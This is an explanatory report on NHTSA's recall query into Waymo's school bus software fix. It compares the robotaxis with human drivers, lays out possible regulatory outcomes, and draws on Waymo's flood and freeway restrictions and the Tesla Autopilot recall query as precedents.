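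### Whether the cars do better than people

When Waymo announced the recall, it made the broader defence that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Peña repeated in January that he was confident the cars' safety performance was "superior to human drivers", and pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision.

Human drivers are a low standard for comparison. They illegally pass stopped school buses an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States, according to survey-based figures from the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services that Blad reported. In January, the Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street.

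However, the 42 million is a total, and comparing human drivers with Waymo requires a rate. Nobody appears to have published a good count of how often American drivers meet a stopped school bus. If they meet one 4.2 billion times a year, they break the law in 1% of encounters; if 42 billion times, in 0.1%. Over the 2,000 weekly encounters assumed for Waymo, those rates would produce 20 and 2 violations a week, respectively. Austin alone recorded about 1.5 a week before the update, and other cities must have had some that nobody recorded. So even with the fault, Waymo's cars could have been far better than human drivers or about the same, depending on how often human drivers meet stopped buses, which is mostly guesswork.

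The two sets of figures also come from different methods. A survey may count many violations that would never lead to a ticket, so comparing it with Waymo's citations would favor Waymo. The January incident doesn't provide a fair comparison either, because NTSB chose to examine it after a Waymo car had passed the bus, and its report doesn't include how many other drivers stopped and waited.

A fairer test could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in Austin, where school bus cameras record violations by both on the same streets and under the same review rules. If Waymo's cars made up 1% of the traffic that met stopped buses but committed 2% of the violations, they would be doing worse than the drivers around them. The district has the violation records, but it would need a traffic estimate and Waymo's data to calculate these shares.

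In December 2025, Peña said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios. If that is right, it matters, because school bus laws exist to protect children from being hit. But children crossing in front of a bus need traffic to stay stopped, and the figure covers driving in general, so it doesn't show whether the fix worked.

Nobody has reported a collision in any of Austin's 26 school bus violations, but 26 cases are too few to show how low the collision risk is. The real risk is surely much lower than one in nine per violation, but by the rule of three, the data rule out only a risk above about that level.

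The comparison also depends on which human drivers Waymo uses. After one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica, the company compared the car with a model of "a fully attentive human driver" and said such a driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. A fully attentive driver who knows the law doesn't pass a loading school bus, so by that standard each of the illegal passes was worse than what the human would have done.

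Critics reply that the law requires every driver to stop. Travis Pickford of the Austin school district's police makes this point in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. State laws make no exception for a driver, human or automated, who passes stopped school buses less often than average.

Waymo installed the faulty release on 3,067 vehicles, so any of them could make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas a human driver's mistake around a school bus usually doesn't spread to other drivers. In October 2026, Claims Journal ran a headline about reports that Waymo planned to expand to 20,000 cars, five times as many as it had. If the new cars encountered school buses as often and failed at the same rate, there would be about five times as many violations.

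Waymo can answer that shared software also makes correction easier. It updated the whole fleet in under two weeks, and nobody could retrain 3,067 human drivers that quickly. That speed is an advantage only if the correction works, which NHTSA is trying to determine.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers does little to show whether the update removed the recalled fault. Before it decided on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, and it still concluded that a recall was warranted. Once Waymo had accepted that the behaviour was a safety defect, it had to correct it. A carmaker whose repaired brakes kept failing couldn't defend the repair by showing that its customers crashed less than average. It is more useful to compare Waymo's updated cars with its own cars before the update, or before the August 2025 release that Waymo says brought out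 the fault.

The comparison with human drivers is more relevant to violations with other causes. A safety defect has to pose an unreasonable risk, and no driving system will handle every school bus perfectly. If the remaining violations were extremely rare by human standards, Waymo could argue that they weren't another defect and that it was right to leave them out of the recall. NHTSA could reply that a risk may be unreasonable even if many people take it, especially when the company can prevent it by making its cars wait.

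## How the recall query could end

ODI can close the query without asking Waymo for anything more. If ODI finds that the cars still have a problem, Waymo will probably file another recall before anyone orders it to, as manufacturers usually do. The table lists the possible outcomes, starting with the mildest.

| Outcome | What would lead to it | Who decides | What Waymo would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
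| Closure without further action | The remedy looks adequate, or the evidence of a remaining problem is weak | ODI | Nothing new |
| Closure after a new recall | The later incidents have a cause that the first recall didn't cover | Waymo, perhaps after pressure from ODI | Report the new defect and fix it |
| Closure after an expanded recall | The recalled fault survives in newer software or exists in other cars | Waymo, perhaps after pressure from ODI | Widen the recall and supply a better fix |
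| Engineering analysis | ODI needs more data or tests | ODI | Answer further questions |
| Recall request letter | ODI has enough evidence of a defect, but Waymo hasn't filed a recall | ODI, sometimes after a panel of NHTSA experts has reviewed the case | File a recall, or refuse and risk an order |
| Formal defect decision | NHTSA concludes that a safety defect exists and Waymo still won't recall | The Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA | Give notice of the defect and remedy it |
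| Remedy order | Waymo hasn't reasonably met its duty to remedy the first defect | The Secretary, after a hearing | Take whatever action the order specifies |
| Civil penalty or consent order | Waymo broke a legal duty, for example by reporting a defect late | NHTSA, which can settle with Waymo | Pay, accept conditions, or both |

Some of these could happen together. Waymo might file a new recall and also pay a penalty for filing it late.

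### Closure without further action

ODI would have good reason to close the query if Waymo's logs showed that the update had removed the recalled fault and that the remaining incidents were isolated. No set number of incidents makes a defect. Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a law firm's guide for car companies, explains that a problem that is negligibly rare isn't a defect, but that fewer occurrences are enough when the consequences are more severe. A car that passes a loading school bus could kill a child, so Waymo would need a very low rate of incidents to argue that they are too rare to be a defect.

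ODI might also conclude that later software had fixed any problems left by the November 2025 update. In 2026, for example, NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon, a feature that moves a car by remote control, after software improvements, according to heise's *Tesla's remote control function*. Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports that Tesla had sent owners six updates. One improved how the cars reacted to moving gates, and another added object detections from a separate neural network.

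A similar ending would suit Waymo, which kept changing its school bus software after the recall. But if one of those later changes corrected a safety defect, Waymo should have reported it as a recall.

Closing the query wouldn't mean NHTSA had found that the fix worked. When NHTSA closed the Smart Summon case, it wrote that the closure did "not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist" and reserved the right to act again.

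ODI's closing resume should explain its conclusions and may be the public's best chance to learn what caused the later violations in Austin. However, NHTSA removes confidential business information from the documents it publishes.

### A new recall or an expanded one

If Waymo files another recall at NHTSA's urging, the agency will classify it internally as an "influenced recall". The process is the same as for any other recall and starts with a Part 573 report.

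In a second report, Waymo would mainly have to choose between describing a different defect and admitting that the old one remained. Its first report covered cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then set off too early. The wording below is invented to show how the two kinds of report might differ.

| Part of the report | Expanded recall | New recall |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | A car that has stopped for a school bus may still set off before the bus turns off its signals | A car may pass a school bus because it doesn't recognise the bus's signals |
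| Cause | The November 2025 update corrected the fault in some situations but not in others | The software misreads certain patterns of flashing lights |
| Vehicles | The cars in the first recall, plus any others whose software has the same fault | Every car whose software misreads the lights |
| Remedy | A further change to make the car stay stopped | Better recognition, or a rule that the car waits when it is unsure |
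| What this would mean for the first recall | The remedy was inadequate | The remedy may have worked, but the recall may have been too narrow |

The line between an expanded recall and a new one isn't always clear. Waymo could keep the original description and add a second cause, such as a wrong answer from a remote agent, and reasonably call the result an expanded recall. Section 30120 of the U.S. Code, which sets out the duty to remedy, has no separate rules for the two. NHTSA's form has a space for the number of a related recall, so Waymo could link either kind of report to the original recall.

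NHTSA's description of the query allows for either the narrow defect Waymo describes or a broader problem. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters story that Coglianese (2026) posted for a Houston radio station, describes the recalled defect as one that makes cars pass buses "after initially slowing or stopping". That matches Waymo's account. But NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, and some of those may be unrelated to a car setting off again.

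Waymo has a reason to prefer a new recall, because it could then maintain that its first fix worked. The choice of report matters much less for the safety of children getting off buses than whether the next remedy works.

### Limits on where the cars drive

The next remedy might combine better driving software with limits on where Waymo's cars can go. Waymo imposed such limits several times in 2026 while it dealt with a defect.

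On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water but drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.

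Waymo listed these limits as an interim remedy while it developed a final one. NHTSA also called them interim in its reply, and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. A limit on driving can therefore count as part of a recall, but in this case it didn't complete the recall.

Waymo had more trouble with freeway construction zones. In April, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

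This time Waymo also decided on a recall, 26E035. The remedy changed both software and operations, according to NHTSA's copy of the report. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them a more suitable priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. The operational changes help Waymo keep cars out of planned construction zones and let remote assistance do more if a car enters one anyway.

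Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the company's next recall filing (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo updated its software on 6 November, the day NHTSA opened the school bus query. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November. Hale (2026) wrote in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the company had no final fix yet, so the cars were staying off freeways.

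Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, about five months after deciding on one for a very similar problem. This doesn't prove that the June remedy failed, because the autumn incidents involved fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while the earlier recall covered only the fifth, and a car can enter a closed lane for more than one reason. But the school bus case could follow the same sequence: a recall, more incidents, another update and then a second recall with restrictions on driving.

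### What a limit near school buses could look like

Austin's school district has already asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses run, which add up to about a third of each weekday, but Waymo refused.

A narrower limit could follow the method Waymo used for floods. The company could mark each scheduled bus stop on its maps and keep its cars off that street for a few minutes before and after the bus is due. It would need current routes from every school district in its service area, and districts might not want to share where children wait. Buses also run late, and widening the time window to allow for delays would close more streets to Waymo's cars for longer.

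Freeways are easier to avoid than school bus stops, because a car can usually take ordinary streets instead. A passenger who lives beside a bus stop may have no other street where the car can pick them up.

Keeping cars away from school buses protects children regardless of why the cars pass the buses, so NHTSA doesn't first have to determine whether the software missed the lights or ranked its priorities wrongly. But the investigation would get no new evidence from the road about whether the software can handle school buses, because the cars would no longer meet them. Waymo would have to use simulation and closed courses to show that the software can handle them before it lifted the limit.

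NHTSA's power to impose such a limit through a remedy order is less certain. Section 30120 doesn't list restricted driving among the possible remedies for a defective vehicle. Waymo adopted its flood and freeway limits on its own. If NHTSA ordered a limit near schools, Waymo could argue that the order went beyond the remedies in the statute. NHTSA could reply that changing an automated car's maps and operating rules is a form of repair.

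### An engineering analysis

ODI could upgrade the query if Waymo's answers left the causes unclear. ODI's engineers could then test the cars around buses with different lights, or in situations where clearing the way conflicts with staying stopped. Waymo would have to answer more questions, but an upgrade alone wouldn't require another recall or take any cars off the road.

NHTSA can expand an investigation when it upgrades it. In October 2024, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that a human driver has to supervise. It was investigating whether the software could detect that poor visibility had degraded its performance and warn the driver, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). That evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. When NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it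 expanded the review to about 3.2 million, heise reported.

ODI could expand the query to include Waymo's sixth-generation cars. That would make sense if they shared the software responsible for the incidents with the cars the query already covers.

### Letters, orders and the courts

If Waymo still hasn't filed a recall and ODI has enough evidence of a defect, ODI can send Waymo a recall request letter. The letter isn't an order, so Waymo could refuse. NHTSA would then have to decide whether its evidence was strong enough for a formal decision.

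Under 49 U.S.C. 30118(b), the Secretary of Transportation must first let the manufacturer argue that there is no defect, or that the defect doesn't affect safety. Any other interested person, which could include parents and school districts, can also present information and arguments. If the Secretary then decides that the defect exists, the Secretary must order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy. The Department of Justice can ask a federal court to enforce a recall.

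A court case could delay the remedy, because the duties in section 30120 don't apply while a court is blocking enforcement of the defect order. In the meantime, the Secretary of Transportation can require a provisional notice to owners under the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*. The notice would do little here, because Waymo owns all the cars and already knows about the problem.

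A remedy hearing under section 30120(e) might suit a failed fix better. NHTSA wouldn't need to prove a new defect, because Waymo has already accepted the old one. Austin's school district could probably apply for a hearing, but the Secretary doesn't have to grant one.

This route works best if the recalled fault is still there. If the later violations had other causes, a new defect decision under section 30118(b) would be easier for NHTSA to defend.

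Waymo could also apply for an exemption from the duty to remedy. The Secretary must grant the exemption after deciding that the defect is inconsequential to safety, but would first have to publish a notice and let the public comment. Waymo would have a hard time showing that the defect is inconsequential, since it accepted in its recall report that the behaviour could increase the risk of a collision.

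### Penalties and consent orders

Even if the defect remained after the recall, NHTSA would have to show that Waymo had broken a duty before it could fine the company. Honigman warns that a manufacturer may face civil penalties if it knows of a safety defect and doesn't file a recall. That could apply if Waymo's records showed that a later update corrected a separate safety defect it had never reported.

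Waymo might also have failed to repair the first defect adequately within a reasonable time. NHTSA has acted on that ground before, in a consent order with the carmaker FCA US for "failure to adequately remedy defective vehicles within a reasonable time". It also lists a consent order with Hyundai and Kia over late recalls and inaccurate reporting.

A consent order is a settlement, so NHTSA and Waymo would negotiate its terms. Waymo might agree, for example, to report every illegal pass to NHTSA for several years or to have outsiders check its school bus tests. Nothing public so far shows that Waymo hid a defect or knowingly left one in place, so a penalty for either would need evidence from the company's own records.

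### The query into Tesla's Autopilot recall

The closest large precedent is RQ24009, NHTSA's query into a software recall of Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA analysed 956 crashes in the investigation before the recall. Quartz reported that in 467 of them, the agency found the software hadn't sufficiently required the driver's attention. ODI also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

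NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December. The query that followed covers about 2.03 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Tesla's remedy had five parts:

- An optional way to switch on Autopilot with a single pull, which also made the whole system switch off if the driver accidentally overrode the steering.
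- Stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic controls away from highways.
- Closer monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on.
- A one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.
- Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

ODI opened the recall query on 25 April 2024, and NHTSA closed the earlier engineering analysis at the same time. NHTSA has now replaced its first Waymo investigation with a query in much the same way.

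ODI had identified 20 crashes involving cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of control on slippery roads. In the other five, the driver had inadvertently overridden the automatic steering while the speed control stayed on. The summary table in the opening resume listed no injuries in the 20 crashes.

NHTSA had other reasons for doubt besides those crashes. Its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and compared cars with and without the remedy, but found no difference in when the warnings began, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could switch it off again, even while driving.

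NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left two other updates out of the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes on wet roads, and the other dealt with high-speed collisions in lanes where drivers must turn. For each update, the agency asked how much Tesla had expected it to reduce crashes, how much it actually had, and whether Tesla would file a recall. If not, Tesla had to give its technical or legal reasons.

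Waymo could face the same questions about the changes it made to its school bus software after November 2025. Its update is more permanent than Tesla's because no passenger or private owner can turn it off, and this case involves no crashes. But NHTSA could test Waymo's remedy as directly as it tested Tesla's, by comparing how the old and new software handle the same encounters with a bus.

The Tesla letter is also a better model for measuring results than NHTSA's December 2025 letter to Waymo, which asked only for each car's total number of bus encounters. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot each week after the recall, separately for cars with and without the remedy. With those figures, NHTSA could compare crash rates.

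NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a closing resume for the Tesla query. If the query was still open in early December 2026, it had lasted more than 31 months, nearly four times the current target. So it shows what can make NHTSA doubt a software remedy, but not yet what the agency does when those doubts are justified.

### How often investigations lead to a recall

Damavandi and Astvansh's *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* covers 577 investigations that NHTSA closed between January 2009 and May 2021. Of these, 309 (54%) led to at least one recall, and 86 of those led to more than one.

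That figure is a weak guide to what will happen to Waymo, because preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses made up 71% of the cases. The other four types, including recall queries, accounted for only 166 cases combined. The share for recall queries could be higher, since the manufacturer has already accepted that a defect existed, or lower, if ODI often finds that the first remedy was adequate.

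The recalls came an average of 164 days before the investigations closed, which supports NHTSA's account that manufacturers usually act while a case is still open. For example, two complaints led NHTSA to begin investigating Tesla seat belts in March 2023. Tesla recalled more than 15,000 Model S and Model X cars that July, and NHTSA closed the case in May 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). If Waymo follows the same pattern, the public will learn of a further remedy from a recall report months before ODI closes the query.

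### When to expect a result

If ODI meets its eight-month target, it will decide by about 6 July 2027. Most schools will have closed for the summer by then, so any new software could be on the cars before the buses return in August.

The target is optimistic by past standards. If the query lasted 320 days, the average in Damavandi and Astvansh's data, it would end in late September 2027. NHTSA's preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving took 517 days, and a query that long would end in April 2028. If ODI instead upgraded the query to an engineering analysis in July 2027 and met its 18-month target for that stage, it would finish in January 2029.

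NHTSA doesn't appear to have published any further step in the query since announcing it on 9 November 2026. The main news since then has been two recalls Waymo filed later that month, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections with manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026) notes in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that the announcement came days after California's freeway ban.

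The traffic control recall is the more relevant of the two to the school bus case because the faults look similar. Rivers wrote that the cars "failed to stay stopped" for police hand signals, which resembles the fault Waymo reported around school buses a year earlier. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since a car could misread an officer's gesture even if its software sets priorities correctly. But ODI could ask Waymo whether the same part of the software was involved. If it was, the school bus fix may have corrected only one case of a more general fault.
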